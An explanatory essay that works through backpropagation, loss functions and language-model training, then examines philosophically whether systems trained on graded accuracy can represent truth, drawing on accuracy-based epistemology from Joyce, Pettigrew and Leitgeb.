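# Can gradient-based training represent truth, or only accuracy?

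## Backpropagation, loss functions and the two meanings of accuracy

Gradient-based training is the standard way of building neural networks, the kind of program behind current image classifiers and language models. An engineer picks a number that measures how badly the program does on a set of examples, rather than writing out what it should do. An algorithm then repeatedly adjusts the program's internal settings by small amounts in whatever direction makes that number fall. This works only if the number varies smoothly with the settings, whereas a statement, on the usual view, is either true or false. Some people conclude from this difference that such training can only optimize for accuracy, which comes in degrees, and that the resulting system cannot represent truth. Judging that conclusion requires some knowledge of how the training works and of the two meanings of "accuracy" used here.

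### One update, worked through

A neural network is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Its units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. A common curve for the last unit is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0 and approaches 1 as z grows, but no finite z gives exactly 0 or 1.

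Suppose a network reads a statement and returns one such number, p = σ(z), which its builders intend as the probability that the statement is true. The statement "Canberra is the capital of Australia" has been labelled true, so the target y is 1. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, a number computed from p and y. The usual loss for this task is cross-entropy, which is −log p if the target is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. At p = 0.7 the loss is 0.36 (with natural logarithms). If the label were "false", the same output would give a loss of 1.20. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) points out that the average loss falls smoothly as predictions get closer to the labels, whereas a count of mistakes changes only when a prediction crosses the decision boundary, the point at which the verdict flips.

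Gradient descent uses the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. It moves every weight a small step against its own slope. For cross-entropy on a logistic output, the slope with respect to z is p − y, where y is the target. When the target is 1, the loss is −log p. Its slope with respect to p is −1/p, and the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so the product is p − 1. The same steps give p when the target is 0. Grosse's lecture notes, *Training a Classifier*, also derive p − y directly from the combined function.

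At p = 0.7 and y = 1 the slope is therefore −0.3, and the minus sign means raising z would lower the loss. Let z be a single weight w times an input of 2, so w is about 0.424. The slope for w is −0.3 × 2 = −0.6. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.1, the weight goes up by 0.06, which raises p to 0.725 and lowers the loss from 0.357 to 0.322. On the next round the slope at z is −0.275, so the step is a little smaller. The steps keep shrinking as p nears 1 but never reach zero, because p never reaches 1.

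In a network with several layers, the 2 in this example would be the output of an earlier unit, and the loss would depend on that output too. The slope of the loss with respect to it is −0.3 × 0.424, or about −0.13. Multiplying this by the slope of the earlier unit's own curve and by each of that unit's inputs gives the slopes for its weights. If a unit feeds several later ones, their contributions add up. Backpropagation does these calculations from the output back towards the input, so that the program computes each slope once and reuses it. A unit whose curve is flat contributes a factor of zero, so every slope calculated through it on that path is zero.

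Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, describe a forward pass, which computes the output of every unit, and a backward pass, which computes the derivatives of the error. A unit can use any input-output function with a bounded derivative. Their first demonstration has some bearing on the question of truth, because its target was a yes-or-no property: whether a row of binary inputs was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible inputs, the network could detect this with only two units between input and output. In a second experiment, on family relationships, they counted the error as zero once an output that should be on had passed 0.8, or one that should be off had fallen below 0.2, because driving the outputs all the way to 1 or 0 would have needed large weights. So from the start people used backpropagation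 on all-or-nothing targets and accepted outputs that came close.

### What a language model has as its target

A language model is a network that takes text and returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a four-word vocabulary in *Speech and Language Processing*. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

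In the training text the next word is "all". The target is then 1 for "all" and 0 for every other word, and the loss is −log 0.44, or 0.82. As in the classifier, the slope for each score is the probability minus the target. The slopes are −0.56 for "all" and +0.33, +0.15 and +0.08 for the other three words, so an update raises the score of "all" and lowers the others. Backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the slope for every weight in the network. The program does this at every position in the text and averages the losses. At each position it feeds in the actual preceding words, whatever the model predicted.

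The text supplies its own targets, so nobody has to label anything. Jurafsky and Martin call the next word "the correct answer", and it is correct as a record of what somebody wrote. Sometimes it also makes a sentence true, as in their example "The square root of 4 is 2". In another of their examples, "The professor said that he", the last word matches the text but does not establish any fact about professors. They warn that a model trained on many such sentences might come to associate professors only with male pronouns.

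Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The target after "is" is "Sydney", so the update raises the score of "Sydney" just as it would if the sentence were true. If nine in ten such sentences name Canberra and one names Sydney, the average loss is lowest when the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.9 and Sydney 0.1. These probabilities are excellent for predicting the next word but poor as estimates of which city is the capital.

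OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes the same point about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text without labels marking statements as true or false. In the paper that the post summarises, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that even fitting the distribution of an error-free corpus leads to a model that generates false statements. The clearest case is arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which can't be inferred from patterns in the rest of the data. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The paper traces these errors to the aim of matching a distribution of text. Its proof does not depend on next-word prediction, a particular network design or the smoothness of the loss.

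Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of training that follow pretraining. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with correct responses, again with cross-entropy loss. In preference alignment, people mark one of two responses as accepted and the other as rejected, and training pushes the model towards the accepted one. These stages train the model towards truth to the extent that the people who write and judge the responses favour true ones. The simple classifier also depends on people's judgement, because its y is a label. If somebody had mislabelled the sentence about Canberra, the slope would have pushed p the other way just as firmly.

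### Why counting mistakes gives no direction

The zero-one loss counts wrong answers by assigning 1 to each wrong answer and 0 to each right one. Cho (2025), in the graduate lecture note *Machine Learning*, introduces it as perhaps the most obvious loss one could imagine and then explains why gradient descent cannot use it.

The earlier one-weight classifier again has an input of 2 and a true statement, and it now returns the verdict "true" whenever p is above 0.5. The table shows the results as the weight moves from a bad value to a good one.

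| Weight w | Output p | Verdict | Zero-one loss | Its slope | Cross-entropy | Its slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | 0.31 | false | 1 | 0 | 1.17 | −1.38 |
| −0.20 | 0.40 | false | 1 | 0 | 0.91 | −1.20 |
| −0.01 | 0.495 | false | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | −1.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.505 | true | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | −0.99 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | true | 0 | 0 | 0.51 | −0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.69 | true | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | −0.62 |

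In the first three rows the verdict is wrong and the weight should increase. The zero-one loss is 1 in all three. A small change to the weight doesn't change the verdict, so the slope is zero. The update rule multiplies the step size by the slope, so the weight stays the same. The loss changes only at w = 0, where it drops from 1 to 0 and its slope is undefined. Cross-entropy has a usable slope in every row, including the rows where the verdict is already right.

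More examples do not help much, because the zero-one loss averaged over a million statements is still flat between its many tiny steps. Cho concludes that the only way to minimize it directly is to try many settings of the weights and keep the best, which is notoriously difficult.

Gradient descent fails on the zero-one loss because the slope of the loss is zero nearly everywhere. People usually explain the failure by saying that the loss is not differentiable, which is true at its jumps but slightly misplaces the difficulty. Isolated points without a slope are only a minor problem. For example, many networks use the rectifier, a function that returns 0 for a negative input and returns a positive input unchanged. Its graph has a corner at zero, so it has no slope there, yet gradient descent works well with it.

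Engineers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. How well a surrogate serves the original goal is a separate mathematical question. Grosse mentions that an algorithm from reinforcement learning can directly minimise the zero-one loss, which counts errors, but far less efficiently.

### Classification accuracy and graded accuracy

In machine-learning papers, "accuracy" normally means classification accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which is 1 minus the average zero-one loss. OpenAI's post uses the word this way and shows that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how often they are wrong. On a set of factual questions called SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 24% of the time and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini on 26%, because the newer model declined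 to answer about half of them.

Graded accuracy is how close a degree of confidence p comes to the truth value y, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. An output of 0.7 for a true statement is more accurate in this sense than 0.6, though both lead to the verdict "true". Philosophers who study degrees of belief measure graded accuracy with scoring rules, such as cross-entropy and squared distance, (p − y)².

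Classification accuracy and graded accuracy can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. If one classifier assigns a probability of 0.51 to each of three true statements, and another assigns 0.99, 0.99 and 0.45, then with a threshold of 0.5 the first gets all three right and the second gets one wrong. The first therefore has higher classification accuracy (100% against 67%). The second has higher graded accuracy, because its average cross-entropy is lower (0.27 against 0.67) and so is its average squared distance (0.10 against 0.24).

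Graded accuracy can be measured in several ways, and the choice affects training. Grosse compares outputs of 0.01 and 0.00001 for a statement whose target is 1. Squared distance gives them nearly the same loss. Cross-entropy gives losses of 4.6 and 11.5, so an improvement from 0.00001 to 0.0001 counts as "getting warmer". The slopes differ even more. At z = −5, where p is about 0.0067, the slope of squared error (halved) is only −0.0066, while the slope of cross-entropy, p − y, is −0.993. With cross-entropy, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) notes, a wrong prediction made with probability 0.9 produces a larger gradient than one made with 0.6. Squared error can do the reverse, so training may barely correct the worst mistakes. Grosse adds that this is sometimes an advantage, since the worst "mistakes" may be mislabelled examples.

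"Differentiable accuracy" thus makes sense only for graded accuracy. Classification accuracy has no derivative at its jumps and a derivative of zero everywhere else. Despite its title, *Differentiable Zero-One Loss via Hypersimplex Projections* (2026) describes the zero-one loss as discontinuous and non-differentiable, and builds a smooth substitute for it on squared error. Below, "accuracy" means graded accuracy wherever it is described as something backpropagation can follow. The truth value is still part of graded accuracy, because the target y in −log p or (p − y)² is exactly 0 or 1 and the algorithm holds it fixed. Backpropagation needs the loss to be smooth only in p and in the weights that produce p.

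## The argument that differentiability rules out truth, premise by premise

Backpropagation can use a graded measure of accuracy, but a bare verdict of right or wrong doesn't tell it which way to adjust the weights. Some people conclude that a system trained this way can never represent truth. Their argument runs as follows.

1. Backpropagation needs a smooth objective, a loss that changes gradually as the weights change.
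2. Truth is two-valued. Every statement is either true or false.
3. So training has to put a graded quantity, accuracy, in the place of truth.
4. A system represents only what its training optimised.
5. So a system trained by backpropagation represents accuracy and does not represent truth.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and line 5 from lines 3 and 4. But the argument mixes claims about three different things: the signal that reaches the weights during training, the functions that a network can compute, and the meaning of the network's internal states. Lines 1 to 3 concern only the signal, and line 4 jumps to meaning. Part of the argument's appeal probably comes from an unstated idea, that a smooth function cannot give a two-valued answer at all. That idea concerns what a network can compute, and a theorem supports it.

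### Published relatives of the argument

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form, though several writers defend parts of it. Wright (2023), in *∂B Nets*, starts from the obstacle in lines 1 to 3. He wants networks that learn Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false, but a network with Boolean weights is not differentiable. So he gives each network a "soft" version with real-valued weights and a "hard" version with Boolean ones. He trains the soft version by backpropagation, then converts the learned weights to exact true/false values, and reports that this conversion loses no accuracy. He treats lines 1 to 3 as an engineering problem and does not draw the conclusion in line 5.

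An undated online essay, *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (I)*, is more pessimistic. It argues that neural networks learn smooth approximations, while much of the world consists of thresholds. One slip ruins a robot's task, one changed word inverts a sentence, and "a proof either holds or it doesn't". On this view, language models hallucinate and contradict themselves because next-word prediction is a smooth proxy for a task with thresholds, and making the models larger will not help. The essay recommends evolutionary search instead, which generates many candidates, scores each one as a whole and keeps the best, without gradients.

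The essay's explanation of hallucination is the weakest part of its argument, because the lower bound on false statements that Kalai and colleagues proved does not depend on a smooth loss. Its argument about robots is stronger. When a robot drops a cup after a long series of movements, the program cannot differentiate through the cup's impact with the floor, and it has no direct way to tell which movement to change.

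The sequel, *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (II)*, concedes that physical processes are most likely continuous and places the discontinuity in the observer instead. In its example, a child touches a hot pot. The pot heated gradually, but the child experienced a single event, "safe" and then "not safe", with "no gradient to descend".

This is mistaken about what has to be differentiable. Backpropagation requires the learner's expectation to be differentiable in its weights, but the pot's temperature doesn't have to vary smoothly with anything. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.01 to "this pot will burn" and the label is 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is −0.99, close to its maximum size of 1, so an all-or-nothing surprise produces a strong correction. The essay calls for learning that scales with the mismatch between belief and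 observation, and cross-entropy already provides it. The same author's *Notes on Optimizing in Non-Differentiable Worlds (III)* defines knowledge as beliefs that resist falsification, and measures its strength by the number and variety of supporting observations, which is also a graded quantity.

The closest published argument to line 4 comes from philosophy. In *Pragmatist Intelligence*, Bikić and Mukherjee (2024) interpret neural networks through neopragmatism, which judges beliefs by their usefulness and denies that they mirror the world. They claim that the way engineers construct networks "excludes the possibility of mirroring the reality inside these networks". Their reasons concern function approximation in general and have little to do with differentiability.

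### What backpropagation needs from truth

Read strictly, line 1 is false, since backpropagation works well with the rectifier, which has no slope at its corner. The program picks a number to use as the slope there, and the choice can matter. *Numerical influence of ReLU′(0) on backpropagation* found that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using 0 gave a test accuracy more than 10 points higher than using 1, though this rests on two runs.

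Engineers can also train networks that contain jumps. In a spiking network, units communicate by emitting brief pulses, and a pulse either happens or does not. But its timing shifts gradually as the weights change, and Goeltz (2026), in *Spiking Matters*, uses equations for the spike times to backpropagate exactly through several layers. Where no such smoothly varying quantity is available, a differentiable approximation may be enough. *Improving Discrete Latent Representations* (2019) describes a method that uses one to supply the missing gradients in networks with discrete, non-differentiable functions. In over 600 experiments across four kinds of task, the method improved image reconstruction by 10% over a standard smooth relaxation of discrete choices.

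The only correct part of line 1 is that some quantity must depend on the weights with a usable slope. People often turn this into the stronger claim that a network's output must change only slightly when its input changes slightly, and the first of the *Notes* essays assumes this. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher whom some might expect to endorse the whole argument, corrected the claim in an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, *Is the universe a computer?* (2022). He described deep learning as searching through possible solutions by following a gradient. The host, Spencer Greenberg, took this to mean that small changes in the input give small changes in the output. Bach replied that a network telling dogs from cats may change its output dramatically after a small change to the picture. Only the changes to the weights have to be small.

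Bach also rejects line 2. He treats truth as a predicate that one assigns by running a procedure, and holds that for a self-referential sentence the procedure may give a different value at every step. But even granting line 2 doesn't advance the argument, because line 2 describes statements, not the states of a believer. A coin under a cup shows either heads or tails, yet somebody who hasn't looked can be 50% sure of heads. That belief comes in degrees even though it is about a two-valued fact.

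Line 3 is right that the loss is graded, but the phrase "in the place of truth" is too strong because the loss still contains the truth value as its fixed target.

### The theorem, and where it stops applying

The theorem, from elementary topology, is that a continuous function (one without jumps) on a connected space is constant if its only possible values are 0 and 1. A space is connected if it cannot be divided into two non-empty open parts that do not overlap. A line is connected, and so is the space of all possible weight settings.

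Let A be the set of points where the function is 0 and B the set where it is 1. For any point in A, continuity keeps the function within 0.5 of 0 at all points close enough to that point, and the only permitted value in that range is 0. So a small neighbourhood of the point also lies in A, which means A is open. B is open by the same reasoning. A and B do not overlap, and together they fill the space. Because the space is connected, one of them must be empty, so the function has the same value everywhere.

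If the network's output on a fixed statement depended continuously on the weights and were always exactly 0 or 1, it would be the same under every possible setting of the weights, so training could never change it. This is the sound part of line 3, and it explains why the outputs have to pass through intermediate values while the network is learning.

The theorem also applies to inputs if they form a connected space. Photographs come close, since one can gradually fade a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. A continuous score that is 0 for the cat and 1 for the dog must take every value in between somewhere along the way. But the same constraint applies to any judge. A person who sorted every blend into "cat" or "dog" would also need a point at which the verdict jumped, however that person had learned to sort.

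Text is different, because strings of tokens form a discrete set, with no string halfway between two others. Every function on a discrete set is continuous, including one that returns 1 for each true statement and 0 for each false one. A network converts tokens into vectors of real numbers, which form a connected space, so a continuous function that outputs both 0 and 1 there must also output the values in between. But those intermediate outputs can all occur at vectors that correspond to no sentence.

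Gradient descent can even reach such a function exactly, as a toy example shows. Let r be the rectifier, and let a network with one weight w compute r(wx + ½) − r(wx − ½). The input x is 1 for a certain true statement and −1 for a certain false one. The output is 0 when wx is below −½, 1 when wx is above ½, and wx + ½ in between, so it has no jumps. At w = 0.2 the network returns 0.70 for the true statement and 0.30 for the false one. With cross-entropy loss and a learning rate of 0.1, three updates take the first output to 0.84, 0.96 and then exactly 1, and the second to 0.16, 0.04 and then exactly 0. The curve is flat at these final values, which does no harm once the outputs are right. But if the weight had started at −0.6, both outputs would have been exactly wrong, and training would have had no gradient to correct them.

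Even where a network's score never reaches 0 or 1, its builders can apply a threshold that turns the score into a verdict. The verdict is not a continuous function, so the theorem does not apply to it. Backpropagation works on the score, so it never has to pass through the threshold. Similarly, a language model's probabilities over the vocabulary vary smoothly with its weights, but at each step the program picks one token, and the reader sees "true" or "false".

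A margin can separate true from false without a jump. We can count any output above 0.99 as "true" and any output below 0.01 as "false", just as a digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0. The 1986 experiments on backpropagation used such a tolerance, with 0.8 and 0.2 as the accepted values. *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026) calls it a "nice feature" of the logistic curve and its relatives that they saturate to values people can interpret as true and false. For the one-weight classifier with an input of 2, any weight above about 2.3 puts the output past 0.99. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the logistic function returns exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, but only because of rounding, which is an accident of the hardware that the argument shouldn't rely on. The margin is the better reply, since later computation only needs to tell the two cases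 apart.

Smooth units can be an advantage in computing functions with yes-or-no answers. In *Analog Versus Discrete Neural Networks*, DasGupta and Schnitger (1996) describe a family of such functions on n bits that networks of sufficiently smooth units can compute with two units. Networks of threshold units, which output only 0 or 1, need a number of units that grows at least in proportion to log n. The result shows that these small smooth networks exist, but it doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find them.

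### From the objective to what the network represents

A network might return the right verdict without representing truth, and a defender will say that this is the argument's point. So the conclusion depends on line 4, the claim that a system represents only what its training optimised.

Line 4 is strange if taken literally, because the training program computes an answer's accuracy outside the network, from the output p and the label. The finished classifier receives a statement and returns p, without a label or a loss. It is hard to see why it should represent a number that it never receives and has no use for. A system that did represent the accuracy of its answer would also have to represent the truth value, because accuracy is closeness to that value. Yet line 5 describes a system that represents accuracy but not truth.

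Line 5 is true if a defender means something looser by it, that the network's states come in degrees and that training pushed them towards a low loss. But then line 5 means only that the network has something like credences, and a credence in a statement is already a state about whether the statement is true.

There is a more general problem with inferring what a network computes from its objective. Suppose a training set contains four statements: "Ankara is the capital of Turkey" and "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", both labelled true, and "Istanbul is the capital of Turkey" and "Toronto is the capital of Canada", both labelled false. One network might learn which city is the capital of each country, while another might learn to answer "false" whenever the city is the country's largest. Both can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, but they disagree on "Paris is the capital of France",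 which the second network's rule makes "false". Both networks had the same objective, so it cannot determine whether a network follows the truth about capitals or follows population.

Fleuret makes a related point in the lecture slides *Reality, Truth, and Artificial Intelligence*, using a plot of blood pressure against age. The same data can be fitted with a straight line or a polynomial curve, depending on which hypotheses the designer allows. Likewise, what a network learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and data as well as on the loss. This is also a problem for optimists, because a well-chosen objective doesn't guarantee a network that tracks truth.

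Networks also learn to represent things that appear nowhere in the objective when doing so helps to lower the loss. In an experiment by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, a network received a person and a relationship, such as "father", and had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, and neither the inputs nor the targets grouped people by age or nationality. After training, some internal units encoded a person's generation, branch of the family and nationality (English or Italian), which should not have happened if line 4 were true. The network also correctly answered the four questions that the researchers had kept out of the training set.

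Humans are another difficult case for line 4. The first *Notes* essay gives evolution as an example of learning without gradients, and evolution selects for survival and reproduction. If a system could represent only what the process that shaped it optimised, people would represent only reproductive success, even though evolution doesn't use gradients. One could fairly answer that people also learn during their lives, reason and check their beliefs against the world, but this answer gives up line 4, because it means that something besides the original objective can determine what a system represents.

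Bikić and Mukherjee offer the fullest defence of something like line 4. They observe that training adjusts a network's parameters until it fits a target function, and that the parameters "need not" reveal anything about the object in the world. They illustrate this with pigeons that experimenters conditioned to "diagnose" breast cancer, which met the experimenters' standard without any concept of illness. This supports the claim that a network can succeed without representing its subject matter, but not their stronger claim that representation is impossible. Some networks could still represent the world while others do not, as with the two networks for capital cities.

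They add that a network processes only electronic signals, with no actual symbols, and that truth and falsity can't be measured in the hardware. But a computer running a proof checker also contains only electronic signals, and its final bit can still stand for "the proof is valid". Their own discussion of rules also counts against their conclusion. Somebody walking silently through a cemetery may be observing a rule of reverence or may just have a sore throat, so a rule that fits the behaviour may not be what produces it. Similarly, the training objective describes what the network's behaviour was adjusted to fit, but leaves open what goes on inside the network.

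Neopragmatism would in any case undermine the differentiability argument, because line 5 needs a difference between accuracy and truth. On the pragmatist view that "if it works, it is true", a network that fits its target would have all the truth there is, so there would be no such difference.

On a weaker and more plausible version of line 4, an internal state represents whatever training shaped it to keep track of. Line 5 is then false for a classifier trained on reliably labelled statements, because training shaped its states to keep track of truth. Training on raw text shapes a language model's states to keep track of what people write next, and they track truth only so far as that helps. The worry is serious here, but it doesn't depend on derivatives, because an evolutionary search that scored its candidates on next-word prediction would have the same problem. Fleuret's slides give an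 example of what training on next-word prediction can produce, in which a publicly available language model wrote that "the best for a woman's career is to be a housewife". He attributes sentences like this to biases in the training text, and a different optimiser would have had the same text to learn from.

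## Accuracy, belief and truth in philosophy

A classifier trained on reliable labels produces numbers that work like credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Whether these numbers count as beliefs depends on criteria that researchers apply to the network's internals. Philosophers ask more generally whether anyone whose beliefs come in degrees can aim at truth. The best-developed answer is that they can, by aiming at graded accuracy.

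Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, holds full beliefs and credences to different standards. A full belief is right or wrong, while a credence in a truth is better the higher it is. He borrows the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates, and treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value. Someone who guesses how many hits a baseball player will get in his next ten at-bats wants the exact number, so a guess of two is just as wrong if the player gets three as if he gets ten. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, and it can sensibly be 3.27 even though the number of hits must be whole.

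A person who estimates 3.27 hits is estimating a whole number, and the fraction doesn't show that they can't think about hits. Likewise, a credence of 0.7 is an estimate of a truth value, which is either 0 or 1.

### Why the best credence is the probability of truth

Squared distance from the truth value is known as the Brier score, after George Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. Suppose a claim is true with probability p and a person has credence c in it. Her penalty is (1 − c)² if the claim is true and c² if it is false, so the penalty she should expect is

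p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p − 2pc + c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term does not depend on c, and the squared term reaches its minimum of zero when c = p. When p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for a credence of 0.7, 0.25 for 0.5 and 0.30 for 1.

The logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy used in training, has the same property. Its expected value is −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c), and its slope with respect to c is (c − p)/(c(1 − c)). The slope is negative when c is below p and positive when c is above p, so the expected loss is lowest at c = p. Philosophers call such measures strictly proper scoring rules.

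Plain distance, |y − c|, is not proper. Its expected value is p + c(1 − 2p), so when p is above 0.5 it keeps falling as c rises. At p = 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.42 for a credence of 0.7 but 0.30 for a credence of 1. Training on plain distance would therefore push a network towards overconfidence.

For a network, p is the share of true claims among those it cannot tell apart. If 70 in every 100 such claims are true, the network minimizes its average Brier penalty by returning 0.7 for all of them. The penalty is then 0.21, because the network cannot separate the true claims from the false ones. Once it can, p is 1 for the true claims and 0 for the false ones, and the lowest possible penalty is zero. A proper score is therefore lowest when the network outputs the truth values themselves, provided it has the information to do so.

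### Joyce's accuracy argument

The laws of probability require that a person's credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. The traditional defence of this rule is that anyone who breaks it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Joyce thought this showed only that such a person is imprudent, and he wanted a reason based on how well the person's beliefs fit the facts.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in P and 0.6 in not-P. If P is true, her total penalty is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52. If P is false, the two terms swap places and the total is again 0.52. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the total would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 either way. She can therefore work out that the second pair of credences is closer to the truth without knowing whether P is true.

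A graph with the credence in P on one axis and the credence in not-P on the other shows why. The two possible truths are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the line between them contains every pair of credences that adds up to 1. The nearest point on this line to (0.6, 0.6) is (0.5, 0.5), and the shortest path to it meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either truth is 0.02 for the step to the line plus 0.50 along it. Moving to (0.5, 0.5) therefore reduces the squared distance by 0.02, whether P is true or false.

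Joyce stated six conditions that he thought any reasonable measure of inaccuracy must meet. From them he proved that for any credences that violate the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate in every possible world. Bruno de Finetti had already proved this result for squared penalties, which he treated as monetary losses.

One condition on a measure of accuracy is that moving a credence closer to the truth value always improves accuracy. This rules out calibration, the match between credences and frequencies. Suppose two of four claims are true. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in each claim has perfect calibration, because half of them are true. Someone with a credence of 1 in both true claims, and credences of 0.1 and 0 in the false ones, has slightly worse calibration, although each of her credences is closer to the truth.

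### Objections, and Pettigrew's development

Joyce's proof depends on six conditions, and Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, rejects two of them. One requires that the midpoint between two different and equally inaccurate sets of credences be strictly more accurate than either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, Joyce's reasoning supports only the claim that the midpoint is no less accurate, and Maher proved that this is not enough for the theorem.

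The choice of measure matters a good deal. Take three claims of which exactly one is true. A credence of ⅓ in each gives a total plain distance from the truth of 4/3, while a credence of 0 in each gives only 1. By this measure, the absurd view that all three are false comes out closer to the truth, whichever claim is true. A defender of Joyce therefore needs a reason to prefer squared distance to plain distance. Propriety is a fairly good reason, and most later versions of the argument assume it.

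Another objection is that pursuing accuracy can conflict with following the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives an example based on work by Easwaran and Fitelson. You know that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and you have credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. Some other pairs of credences are more accurate however the coin lands, but none of them keeps the 0.7 for heads. If you keep it, lowering your credence in tails makes you more accurate only if the coin lands heads, and raising it makes you more accurate only if the coin lands tails. Following the argument therefore seems to require giving up the one credence that your evidence supports.

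Richard Pettigrew, who has extensively developed Joyce's approach, takes the goal of matching one's evidence seriously. *Accuracy and Evidence* (Pettigrew, 2013) considers four ways of making that goal precise, one of which treats it as a side constraint on the choice of credences. *A New Epistemic Utility Argument for the Principal Principle* (Pettigrew, 2013) contrasts Joyce's assumption that the ideal credence is the truth value with an assumption from Pettigrew's own earlier work, that it is roughly the objective chance.

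For the trick coin, the ideal credence in heads would be 0.7 on the chance view, and 1 or 0 on Joyce's. But the expected Brier penalty is lowest at 0.7 on either view, so someone can keep truth as the target and still have a reason to match the chances. Pettigrew's later argument takes this approach. It rules out a set of credences if some rival set has a better expected score under every possible assignment of chances. A family of rules for rational belief then seems to follow from accuracy alone. Meacham doubts this, because the principles of choice behind these arguments may conflict, and some may rest on considerations other than truth.

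The argument also assumes that a belief does not alter the fact it is about. Suppose a mind reader controls whether P is true. He will make P true if your credences in P and not-P are 0.8 and 0.1, and will otherwise give P whichever truth value makes your credences less accurate. The incoherent pair is then your best choice. Joyce and Pettigrew accept this exception.

None of these objections is that graded accuracy replaces truth. Critics dispute how to measure closeness to truth and what else matters besides it.

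### From credence to belief

A more serious problem for graded states is the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner, so for each ticket the credence that it will lose should be 0.999. If that is enough for belief, a person should believe that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on up to ticket 1,000. Together these beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which she knows is false.

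If A is true and B is true, then "A and B" is true, but a person can have high credence in each of many claims and low credence in their conjunction. Suppose someone knows that exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets will win, and that each is equally likely to. Her credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. Her credence that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose is 0.998, that the first hundred will all lose is 0.9, and that all of them will lose is 0. Raising the standard for belief to 0.9999 would not solve the problem, because it would recur in a bigger lottery. Greater accuracy would not solve it either, because 0.999 is already the best credence her evidence allows for each ticket.

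Her total Brier penalty for the thousand credences is 0.999. It would be 1 if she were certain that each ticket would lose, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes careful credences from contradictory ones. The logarithmic loss does distinguish them, since it is about 7.9 for the careful credences and infinite for the contradictory ones.

One reply is that belief is just credence above some threshold, a view called the Lockean thesis after John Locke, and that we should accept the inconsistency. Suppose a true belief scores R, a false one scores −W and suspending judgement scores 0. Believing a claim with credence p then has an expected score of pR − (1 − p)W, which is positive when p is above W/(R + W). If R is 1 and W is 9, the threshold is 0.9. Believing of every ticket that it will lose gives 999 true beliefs and one false one, which score 999 − 9 = 990 whichever ticket wins. The inconsistent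 set is therefore certain to score higher than suspending judgement on every ticket, which scores 0.

The threshold depends on what the believer cares about. It is 0.6 when R = 2 and W = 3, and about 0.67 when R = 1 and W = 2, so two people who both have a credence of 0.65 can reasonably differ over whether to believe.

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps beliefs consistent by requiring more than a high credence. The strongest claim that a person believes must keep a credence above one half whatever she learns, provided that what she learns is compatible with it. She also believes everything that follows from this claim, so her beliefs cannot contradict each other. Suppose a detective has a credence of 0.9 that the butler did it, 0.08 that the cook did and 0.02 that the gardener did. The claim that the butler did it meets this requirement, because ruling out the others can only raise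 its credence. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim that one of tickets 1 to 999 will win has a credence of 0.999, but it does not meet the requirement. If she learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 1,000, its credence falls to 0.5. Every claim that excludes some ticket fails in the same way, so she does not believe of any ticket that it will lose.

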